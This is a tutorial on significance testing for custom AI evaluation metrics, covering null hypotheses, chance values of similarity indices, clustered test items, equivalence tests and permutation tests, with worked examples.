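# Significance testing for custom AI evaluation metrics whose sampling distribution is unknown

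## What a significance test needs and what a custom metric lacks

A significance test is a way to judge whether a measured result is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Statisticians have worked out how averages, percentages and counts vary by chance, and statistical software includes these results. But people who evaluate AI systems often write their own rule, or *metric*, for turning many model outputs into one number, such as the severity of the worst of five answers or an index of how similar two neural networks are internally. A custom metric has no published table of the values it takes by chance. The logic of the test still holds, but the evaluator has to work out how the metric varies by chance.

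### The parts of a test

A metric might count how many of 20 yes-or-no quiz questions a language model answers correctly. A model that scores 15 on one quiz might score 13 or 17 on another of the same kind. The metric's *sampling distribution* describes how often each score would occur over many such quizzes.

"Fresh" needs a precise definition even here. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on this fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions were sampled, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

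The *null hypothesis* is the claim that there is nothing of interest to find, which the evaluator tries to reject. For the quiz, it could be that the model guesses and has an even chance of getting each question right. The *null distribution* is the distribution of the metric's values when the null hypothesis is true. A model that guesses averages 10 correct answers and gets 15 or more in 2.1% of quizzes. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed, so the model's score of 15 has a p-value of 2.1%.

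The *false-alarm rate* of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis. Before seeing the score, the evaluator picks a *nominal level*, the false-alarm rate the test is supposed to have, commonly 5%. A score of 14 has a p-value of 5.8%, so the test rejects guessing only from 15 upwards. Because scores move in whole questions, the actual false-alarm rate is 2.1%. A rate below the nominal level is harmless. The failure to worry about with custom metrics is a rate above it, such as a nominal 5% test that raises false alarms 20% of the time.

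*Power* is how often the test detects an effect of a stated size. A model with a true accuracy of 80% gets at least 15 questions right in about 80% of quizzes, but one with a true accuracy of 60% does so in only 13%, so this quiz will usually fail to detect a modest ability. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For 15 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 91%. The 95% means that 95% of the intervals contain the true value over many valid uses of the method, not that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

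The p-value is misread even more often. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, since the calculation assumes that it is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation also depends on every other assumption about the study. A small p-value on the quiz may mean that the model knows some answers, or that somebody ran ten quizzes and reported the best. With a custom metric, it may also mean that the evaluator built the wrong null distribution. Wasserstein and Lazar point out in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, because a large enough sample makes a trivial difference significant. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review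 of 55 studies, found these mistakes widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

### Why a plain accuracy is easy

The 2.1% is the share of equally likely outcomes with 15 or more right answers: twenty guesses can produce 1,048,576 patterns of right and wrong, and 21,700 of those have at least 15 right. In general, if each of n independent questions has the same chance p of a correct answer, the probability of exactly k correct is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. This is the binomial distribution. Calculating it requires only n and p, and the null hypothesis specifies p.

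Larger tests allow a shortcut. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution, almost regardless of how the individual values are distributed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this to language-model evaluations. For a measured accuracy s on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval is s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A model that scores 75% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 72.3% to 77.7%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that this method usually gives error bars that are too small when there are fewer than a few hundred questions.

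Miller considers resampling unnecessary for ordinary scores but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes and estimators. Most custom metrics fall under that exception.

### Four ways a custom metric departs from this

**A metric's chance value may not be zero.** Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. It computes a table for each network of how similarly that network represents each pair of inputs, then scores the agreement between the two tables from 0 to 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two sets of independent random numbers, with 200 samples in 8,192 dimensions, although one would expect unrelated networks to score near 0.

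This happens because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Both tables therefore have large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere, so they agree very well. For Gaussian noise with n samples and d dimensions, the chance value is about d/(d + n), which gives 0.976 for these numbers and 0.01 for 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples. The problem has been public since at least 2024, when *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reported a similar experiment on random matrices.

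Other indices have different chance values. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a score based on shared nearest neighbours has an expected chance value of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is 1%. A score of 0.3 on one index can therefore be far above chance while a score of 0.9 on another is below it.

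A correction to the formula lowered Tang and colleagues' random-number score to 0.001. But when they applied the corrected index to seven real language-model architectures with randomly reset weights, most pairs still scored between 0.31 and 0.54. Although these networks had learned nothing, sharing a general design and processing the same text was enough to produce those scores. Which of these numbers counts as "chance" depends on the null hypothesis.

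Safety evaluators care more about the worst answer than the average one, so their metrics may use a maximum or a percentile. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) includes a score called Worst@k. The model answers each of 60 clinical cases ten times, and the evaluators draw k of the ten scores, keep the lowest and average over the cases. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst run over all random seeds and the mean of the worst 20% of runs, among other quantities.

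Such numbers change with the number of samples even when the model stays the same. If each answer has a 10% chance of being severe, the worst of five answers is severe 41% of the time, and the worst of fifty is severe 99.5% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of test queries when it answered each once with its most likely output. With 10,000 random samples per query, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of queries. More sampling can also reverse the ranking of two models. One Llama model produced harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B until the evaluators took 1,000 samples per query.

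Theory exists for maxima and percentiles, but its results depend on the tail of the distribution, where an evaluator has the least data.

**A ratio or a composite.** Suppose a safeguard cuts harmful answers from 6 in 100 to 3 in 100, and the metric is the ratio of the two counts, 2. Fresh prompts might give counts of 8 and 2, for a ratio of 4, or 4 and 5, for a ratio of 0.8. Small changes in the denominator produce large, lopsided changes in the ratio, which is undefined if the denominator is zero. CKA is also a ratio. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning no formula whose average over repeated samples equals the true value, and that an index that rescales its inputs this way needs more samples than one that does not.

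Composite metrics combine several such operations. The main statistic in *SHARP* (2026), a benchmark of social harm, adds up risk on a logarithmic scale over bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, then averages the worst 5% of 901 prompts. Each model's score therefore depends on about 45 prompts, which vary by model, and no standard formula covers a statistic built this way.

**Dependent inputs.** Both the binomial formula and the central limit recipe assume that the questions are independent. Many test sets violate this by design. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several of its questions. Using the same DROP answers, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as much, when allowing for the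 shared passages. The 9,622 questions therefore provide roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in translation, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times as large. A custom metric built on rewordings of a few scenarios has the same problem, usually without a ready-made correction.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. An old and a new version of a model each answer eight risky scenarios five times. Every answer gets a severity from 0 (harmless) to 10. For each scenario, the evaluator subtracts the old version's highest severity from the new version's highest severity. If the new version's answers score 2, 7, 1, 3 and 2 and the old version's score 1, 2, 0, 3 and 2, the difference is 7 − 3 = 4. The metric is the average of the eight differences, and a positive value means that the new version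 is worse. The scenarios form four families, each with two variations on one theme.

| Family | First scenario | Second scenario | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The differences sum to 15, so the metric is 15/8 = 1.875. Is the new version worse, or could two runs of the same model differ by this much?

The chance value is easy to establish. If the versions behave identically and each answers five times, the average difference over many repeats is zero. (If the new version answered ten times and the old one five, the new one would look worse only because of the extra draws.) The spread is harder to establish because it depends on how often each version produces a rare, severe answer, and five answers per scenario reveal little about that. This would hardly matter with several hundred independent scenarios,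 since the metric is an average of differences and the central limit theorem would apply, but there are only eight.

An evaluator who applies the textbook formula anyway gets a standard error of 0.55 and a 95% interval from 0.80 to 2.95, which is entirely above zero. If the families are the independent units, there are only four data points, the family averages, and the standard error rises to 0.75. With so few values, the textbook multiplier also rises from 1.96 to 3.18. The interval becomes −0.50 to 4.25, which includes zero, so the difference is no longer significant. Neither interval is very reliable, because both rely on a normal approximation for a handful of whole-number differences between maxima.

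### How rarely evaluators test at all

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, writes that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues narrowed 46,114 articles from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded these articles and found that 16.0%, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) repeats the finding in nearly the same words. Arawjo's paraphrase is looser, since a paper could report some other statistic, such as agreement between human raters, and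 still fall outside the 16%.

The 16% figure comes from a sample that ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It counts papers that used statistics, whether or not they used them correctly. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 across all the questions on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, 81.3% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match, for which a ready-made formula exists. Statistics are harder to apply to a custom metric, and researchers who use one have no obvious reason to apply them more often.

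Official guidance does not yet fill this gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that outside evaluators use power analysis and baselines. How to build one's own evaluation and how to interpret the results are outside the document's scope.

### The order of work

The evaluator starts by stating the null hypothesis precisely enough to generate data under it. For the severity metric, the null hypothesis might be that within each family, it makes no difference which version is called new. The evaluator can then build the null distribution by shuffling the labels or by simulating runs in which nothing has changed. The significance threshold is the value that the metric exceeds under the null no more often than the nominal level allows. If the evaluator tried several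 metrics or prompts and kept the most striking result, the threshold has to be higher to account for the search. If a language model assigned the severities, its scoring errors need a separate correction. Finally, the evaluator runs the whole procedure many times on data with no effect and counts the false alarms. A nominal 5% test should raise a false alarm in about 5% of those runs, or fewer.

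## Stating the null hypothesis and choosing what to resample

A usable null hypothesis specifies exactly which effect is absent and what would change from one repeat of the evaluation to the next. "The new version is no worse than the old one" is too vague to generate data from, because it doesn't specify whether "worse" refers to the average answer or the worst of five, or whether the claim covers only the eight scenarios in the test or others like them.

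### Five null hypotheses

| Null hypothesis | A question it fits | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between systems | Does the new version of a model give more severe answers than the old one? | The versions differ on this metric |
| No relationship between two sets of measurements | Do a lie detector's scores track human labels of the same conversations? | The scores carry some information about the labels |
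| Performance at chance | Does a model answer yes-or-no questions about a dangerous procedure better than a guesser? | The model has some relevant ability |
| No better than a random mechanism | Does one part of a network reproduce the network's behaviour better than a random part of the same size? | The choice of part mattered |
| An effect no larger than a stated tolerance | Does a safety filter cost more than 2 points of accuracy? | The cost exceeds the tolerance |

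The same result can reject one null hypothesis but not another. Suppose a model answers 560 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Random guessing would score at least that high less than once in 10,000 quizzes, so the result rejects chance performance. But if the evaluator only cares about an ability that lifts accuracy above 55%, the null hypothesis is that true accuracy is at most 55%. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 55% would score at least 560 in about 27% of quizzes, so the result does not reject this null.

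The p-value also depends on whether the null hypothesis specifies a direction. In the severity example from the previous section, with the four families as units, the textbook formula gives a p-value of 8.7% for "the versions do not differ" and 4.3% for "the new version is no worse". Either null is legitimate, but an evaluator who picks the direction after seeing the data raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%.

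A null hypothesis of "no difference" must also specify which feature of the scores is the same. Two versions can have the same average severity while one varies more from answer to answer, and that version will have the higher worst-of-five score. Resampling both versions' answers from one common pool tests whether the whole distributions are the same, so a difference in spread alone may lead to a rejection.

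### What to resample

The *resampling unit*, the thing an evaluator shuffles or redraws as a whole, determines how widely the conclusion applies. In the severity example, an evaluator who keeps the eight scenarios and redraws only the answers learns whether the new version behaves worse on those eight. Redrawing scenarios within each family supports a claim about further variations on the same four themes. Redrawing whole families supports a claim about new themes if the four resemble a random sample of the themes that matter.

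All of this applies to one trained copy of each version. A claim about the training method requires several models trained the same way, with each training run treated as one unit. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, a 2026 comparison of network designs, includes two training runs of the same design that differ only in random seed. Their prediction errors differed by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021. An evaluator with one run per design could easily have attributed such a gap to the design.

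Other random steps in making a model can matter just as much. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods for compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, first need calibration on a sample of text. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, ran both methods with five different samples. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample was enough to reverse which method scored higher.

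Safety disclosures often leave the unit of analysis unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Anthropic's language model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. If prompts are the units, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate their share.

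Kaur makes a similar point about red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour. If they adapt each attempt to the last reply, a hundred attempts form one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or seed.

Collecting more answers to the same scenarios cannot replace adding scenarios. Miller shows that the variance of an average score has one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. Sampling K answers per question divides only the second part by K. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

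Still, the variation among answers affects the p-value. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, studied this effect in comparisons of two language systems scored against human ratings. Their null hypothesis was that both systems' responses to an item come from the same distribution. To generate data under this hypothesis, they pooled the two systems' responses to each item and drew new responses for both from the pool. They simulated test sets of 1,000 items with five responses each. Simulating the data also let them calculate the correct p-value from fresh data and compare it with the p-value from a single test set.

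When the systems differed slightly, redrawing the items and keeping all five responses gave a p-value within 0.002 of the correct one. Redrawing the items but keeping only the first response gave a p-value that was off by 0.063, which is more than the 0.05 significance level. These are best-case errors, each taken from the metric with the smallest error for that resampling method.

Using all the responses did not always reduce the error. One randomly chosen response per item did as well as all five at that small difference, but its error was 0.053 against 0.006 when the systems were identical. When the simulation was fitted to social-media comments that five people each had rated for toxicity, keeping all responses gave errors of at most 0.006 for the three smallest differences, while keeping only the first gave errors of at least 0.024. The simulations assumed normally distributed responses,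 so the errors may differ in size for a severity score that is nearly always zero.

### How dependent items shrink the sample

Statisticians call a group of related items, such as the DROP questions about one passage, a cluster. They measure how much information the dependence costs with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of items per cluster and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If r is 0, the items are effectively independent. If r is 1, every item in a cluster gives the same result, and the effective sample size is the number of clusters. The formula assumes clusters of equal size. Confidence intervals widen by a factor of the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22% wider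 (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, the measured r is 0.258 across 2,400 answers, with about 20 answers per prompt. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carry about as much information as 407 independent ones. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4 for 25 prompts per template and an r of only 0.1.

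In the severity example, r is about 0.67 with two scenarios per family, so the design effect is 1.67 and the eight scenarios give about as much information as five independent ones. Four families are too few to estimate r well, so these figures are only rough.

The correction can also be misapplied. When every model answers every prompt, an evaluator can compare the models within each prompt, which removes the prompt's difficulty from the comparison. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies the design effect to comparisons between groups of prompts but not to comparisons between models. Pairing can still leave some dependence. The severity example already uses differences within scenarios, but those differences still resemble each other within a family.

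The unit to resample depends on how the evaluator chose the items and assigned the conditions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, takes this principle from the econometrics literature. If someone wrote four themes and then two scenarios for each, the themes are the units for a claim about new themes, even if answers within a theme show little correlation. Shuffling must therefore move all of a theme's scenarios together. A later section covers how many such clusters to collect.

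### Testing circuits against several null hypotheses

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested the same circuits against several kinds of null hypothesis in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. A *circuit* is a small part of a neural network that researchers believe carries out a particular task. It consists of some of the connections, or edges, between the network's components. To run a circuit alone, researchers cut all the other edges and replace the values they carried with either zeros or the values the network computes for a similar input with the key words changed. A circuit is *faithful* to the extent that it then reproduces the full network's scores on the task.

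The study covers six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a network, so these circuits are correct by construction. One computes the proportion of a given symbol in a sequence and the other reverses a sequence. Earlier researchers had found the remaining four in trained networks:

- The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- The indirect-object circuit works out which of two people receives something.
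- The greater-than circuit completes a date range with a later year.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

Three strict tests take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full network on the same input. Under its null hypothesis, the true share of inputs where this happens is between 40% and 60%.

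The independence test removes the circuit and compares the scores of the rest of the network with those of the full network. If the circuit alone performs the task, the two sets of scores should be unrelated. Shi and colleagues measured the relationship with an index called HSIC and found its null distribution by shuffling one set of scores.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these were useless, and measured how much the score changed when they removed an edge from such a path. For each edge of the original circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score by more than the change measured for over 90% of the useless edges. Rejecting the null hypothesis marks the edge as unnecessary.

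| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit scores higher) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | passes by design | passes (1.000) | passes |
| Tracr, reversal | passes by design | passes (1.000) | passes |
| Induction | fails (3%) | passes (0.669) | passes |
| Indirect object | fails (24%) | fails (0.01) | fails |
| Greater-than | fails (7%) | fails (0.000) | fails |
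| Docstring | fails (10%) | fails (0.01) | unclear |

In the paper's results table, a tick means that the test did not reject the null hypothesis, although the caption states the opposite. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis, and the appendix explains that retaining the null counts as passing.

The docstring circuit has a tick for minimality and is described as passing in the main text. According to the appendix, however, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differed significantly from the useless ones. The Tracr circuits have ticks for equivalence because they score exactly the same as the full network. Those ticks don't come from the test, which counts wins and can't handle ties.

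Two flexible tests compare the circuit being tested with random circuits. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits per comparison, the test rejects the null at the 5% level if the circuit is more faithful than at least 96 of them. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 30% the size of the full network. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful even than random circuits 90% the size of the full network.

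The indirect-object circuit fails to match the network but beats nearly all random alternatives. These findings are compatible because they reject different null hypotheses. However, "better than random" is a modest claim. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

The partial-necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include any edge, this was no longer true of the docstring circuit.

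In a further check on the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, removing the entire network did less damage than removing the circuit. This happened only when the removed values were replaced with values from altered inputs, not with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

### When the favourable claim is the null hypothesis

In the strict tests, a circuit passes when the test finds no evidence against it, so a small sample makes it more likely to pass. A circuit that scores higher than the network on 24% of inputs, as the indirect-object circuit does, would wrongly pass the equivalence test about 4% of the time with 100 inputs and about 73% of the time with ten.

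Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the null hypothesis. This matters most for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test with an HSIC value of 0.001. The indirect-object and docstring circuits failed with the same value to three decimals. HSIC values from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the induction circuit's pass may reflect a noisier test as much as a better circuit.

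The same problem affects any evaluation where "no difference" is the desired result, such as a test of the claim that a safety filter does not reduce accuracy. The remedy is to make the unfavourable claim the null hypothesis, which requires defining how much difference is acceptable.

### The objection to exact null hypotheses

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Two separately trained models almost never have exactly the same true accuracy, so an exact null hypothesis of no difference is nearly always false, and a test with enough data will reject it. Suppose the true accuracies differ by half a percentage point, and exactly one model is right on 10% of questions. A test at the 5% significance level detects the difference about 8% of the time with 1,000 questions, 80% of the time with 31,000 and practically always with 200,000. Critics conclude that the result of such a test depends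 mostly on the sample size.

This objection is weaker when the null hypothesis can be exactly true, as when a model is guessing or both sets of answers come from the same weights. In a small study, a rejection also provides evidence about which system is better. But the objection holds when two different models are compared on a large number of questions, because a rejection then adds little to what was already known.

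If the null hypothesis allows a tolerance of 2 points, meaning that the difference is at most 2 points, rejecting it shows that the difference is too large to ignore. The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the difference is at least 2 points in either direction, so rejecting it shows that the difference is smaller than 2 points.

The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests separately whether the difference is above −2 and whether it is below +2, each at the 5% level, and declares equivalence only if both tests reject. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. Too little data now makes equivalence harder to claim. The circuit "equivalence test" above has a tolerance but keeps equivalence as the null hypothesis, so it is not this type of test. In a TOST version with the same tolerance, no circuit could pass on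 ten inputs.

A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the two languages for four models. The largest gap was 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 10 points.

More often, the data establish neither. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In the older group, mostly community compressions of 2023 models, 4.9% of comparisons established equivalence within 2 points, 26.5% showed a significant difference and 69.2% showed neither. These add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons showed both. In a newer group from one vendor, 77.7% showed neither. In the severity example, the 90% interval with families as units runs from 0.12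 to 3.63, so with a tolerance of 1 point the data also don't show whether the difference is acceptable or too large.

The number of questions that an equivalence test needs depends on how often the two models disagree. For right-or-wrong questions, Singh uses

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / t)²

where d is the share of questions that only one model gets right and t is the tolerance. The formula gives an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if the true difference is zero. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, d was typically 0.14, so a tolerance of 2 points requires 2,164 questions. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number.

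### What tolerances leave unsolved

The choice of tolerance can determine the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found five of ten pairs of networks equivalent with a tolerance of 0.02 and all ten with 0.03. Singh found no numerical tolerance stated in advance for any of 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original.

Other papers justify their tolerances. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows a difference of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows 5 points between top models because the next tier is 30 to 48 points away, and it repeats the test with tolerances of 3 and 7 points. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*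 (2026) bases its tolerance on variation it had measured between layers of the same network. However, the 5-point tolerance in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) equals the smallest effect that would support a competing explanation, so a finding of equivalence does not rule that explanation out, as the paper acknowledges.

Reporting a confidence interval as well lets readers apply their own tolerance, but the interval can be misleading if the unit is poorly chosen. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, tests whether a model's randomness setting affects its scores. It treats translations of the same English sentence into several languages as independent, which it acknowledges is a simplification. If the results for those translations are correlated, the interval is too narrow and equivalence is too easy to establish.

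Models with the same average score can also behave differently. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Such changes may be harmless in a quiz, but a safety evaluator would want to know which answers changed.

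Choosing a tolerance is harder for custom metrics. Most readers have a sense of what two points of accuracy mean, but few could say whether a difference of 0.05 on a network-similarity index matters. Shuffling and resampling can show how much such an index varies by chance, but setting the tolerance requires evidence about the practical effects of a given difference.

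## Shuffling labels to build the null distribution

A permutation test builds the null distribution from data the evaluator already has. The evaluator repeatedly shuffles the labels, such as "old version" and "new version", and recalculates the metric after each shuffle. If the labels make no difference, the metric under the real labels should look like one of the shuffled values.

The statistician Ronald Fisher described the idea in 1935 with an example that Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh retell in *Randomization Inference* (2024). A colleague claims to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and presents them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups are milk-first, so a guesser has a 1/70 (1.4%) chance of getting all eight right. Fisher doesn't need to know how taste judgments vary, because he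 only has to count arrangements. An evaluator comparing two training methods, with four training runs per method, can likewise count the 70 ways to assign the method labels to the eight runs.

### The steps for three designs

The simplest design has two independent groups. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 risky requests in Welsh and 80 different ones in English, and the metric is the average severity of the Welsh answers minus that of the English answers.

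1. Calculate the metric with the real labels.
2. Pool all 100 answers and deal them at random into a group of 20 and a group of 80.
3. Recalculate the metric from the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible deal or, if there are too many, for several thousand random ones.
5. Find the share of deals, counting the real one, in which the metric is at least as high as its real value. This is the one-sided p-value. For a two-sided test, ignore the signs and compare sizes.

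In a paired design, both systems produce a result for every item, as when two versions of a model answer the same scenarios.

1. Subtract the old version's result from the new version's result on each scenario, and average the differences.
2. Flip the sign of each difference with probability one half. This has the same effect as swapping the two versions' answers to that scenario.
3. Average the differences again.
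4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every pattern of signs, or for several thousand random ones.
5. Find the share of patterns, counting the real one, whose average is at least as high as the real average.

Flipping signs is a shortcut for metrics that average or add up differences. For any other metric, the evaluator swaps the outputs themselves and recalculates the metric. In teaching slides on significance tests for language processing, Riezler and Hagmann recommend this for scores such as BLEU, which rates a translation by combining several counts of matching phrases.

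The third design is for testing whether two measurements of the same items are related. For example, a lie detector might score 200 conversations that people have also rated for deceptiveness.

1. Calculate the correlation, or any other index of agreement, between scores and ratings.
2. Leave the scores where they are and shuffle the ratings among the conversations.
3. Recalculate the index.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
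5. Find the share of pairings, counting the real one, with an index at least as high as the real value.

Shi and colleagues used this design for their independence test of circuits. It also works for CKA, the network-similarity index that was 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. Shuffling the rows of one set would again give values near 0.976, so the evaluator would see that the original score is unremarkable. But the null hypothesis is only that the two networks' representations are unrelated, so rejecting it doesn't show that training made them similar.

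In every design, the evaluator has to shuffle whole resampling units and preserve any grouping in the data. For example, if each of ten topics contains both Welsh and English requests, the evaluator should shuffle the language labels within topics. Otherwise, some shuffles will put most of the dangerous topics in one language group, which could not have happened in the real data.

### Why it works for any metric

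The test assumes that the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that relabelling them does not change their joint distribution. If the null hypothesis is true, every arrangement of the labels is therefore equally likely, given the pooled results.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible arrangements, each with a different value of the metric. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if the real arrangement is among the 50 with the highest values. Under the null hypothesis, all 1,000 are equally likely, so the test rejects with probability 50/1,000, or 5%. This is true whatever the pooled results are, so the overall false-alarm rate is also 5%. If arrangements tie, the rate can be lower but not higher.

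This argument doesn't depend on the sample size or the formula for the metric, and it doesn't assume a bell curve. The data need not be numbers, as long as the metric turns them into a number. Ritzwoller and colleagues credit the statistician Wassily Hoeffding with the general proof, which dates from 1952.

The choice of metric affects the test's power. If the metric uses little of the data, or if one extreme answer can change it a lot, the test still has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but it will often miss a real difference.

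An evaluator can make exchangeability true by assigning conditions at random. If a random number generator decides which scenarios get a new safety prompt, the evaluator can shuffle the assignments by the same procedure. Without random assignment, exchangeability is an assumption that can fail. For example, if the old version answered in March through one interface and the new version in June through another, the two groups also differ in date and interface, and either difference could cause a rejection.

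Shuffling can also reveal that a metric's chance value is not what researchers assumed. One example comes from research on the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that players are more likely to score after a streak of hits. In the 1980s, Gilovich and colleagues had players from Cornell University's teams take 100 shots each. For each player, they calculated the share of hits after several hits in a row minus the share after several misses in a row. They compared this difference with a textbook distribution centred on zero, found no convincing evidence of a hot hand and concluded that the belief was a fallacy.

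However, the metric's chance value is below zero. In three fair coin tosses, the share of heads among tosses that follow a head averages 5/12, not 1/2, across the sequences that contain such a toss. When Miller and Sanjurjo shuffled each player's hits and misses in 2018, the null distribution was centred below zero, and they argued that the bias had hidden a real hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano later found that this evidence came entirely from one player, whose p-value was 0.08% for streaks of three. Without that player, the sample is too small to reject pure chance, even with the chance value corrected by shuffling.

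### The eight scenarios by hand

The constructed example from the opening section has eight differences in worst-of-five severity between a new and an old version of a model: 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1. They sum to 15. The test can use sums instead of averages because dividing every sum by eight would not change their order.

Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns. The sum is 17 when all the signs are positive, and making a difference of size s negative lowers it by 2s. So the sum is at least 15 only if all the signs are positive or exactly one of the three differences of size 1 is negative.

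| Sum | Patterns with this sum | Patterns with at least this sum | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 15 | 3 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 13 | 5 | 9 | 0.035 |
| 11 | 9 | 18 | 0.070 |

The one-sided p-value is 4/256, or 0.016. By symmetry, another four patterns have a sum of −15 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 8/256, or 0.031. The table shows that a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis for sums of 13 or more, with an actual false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

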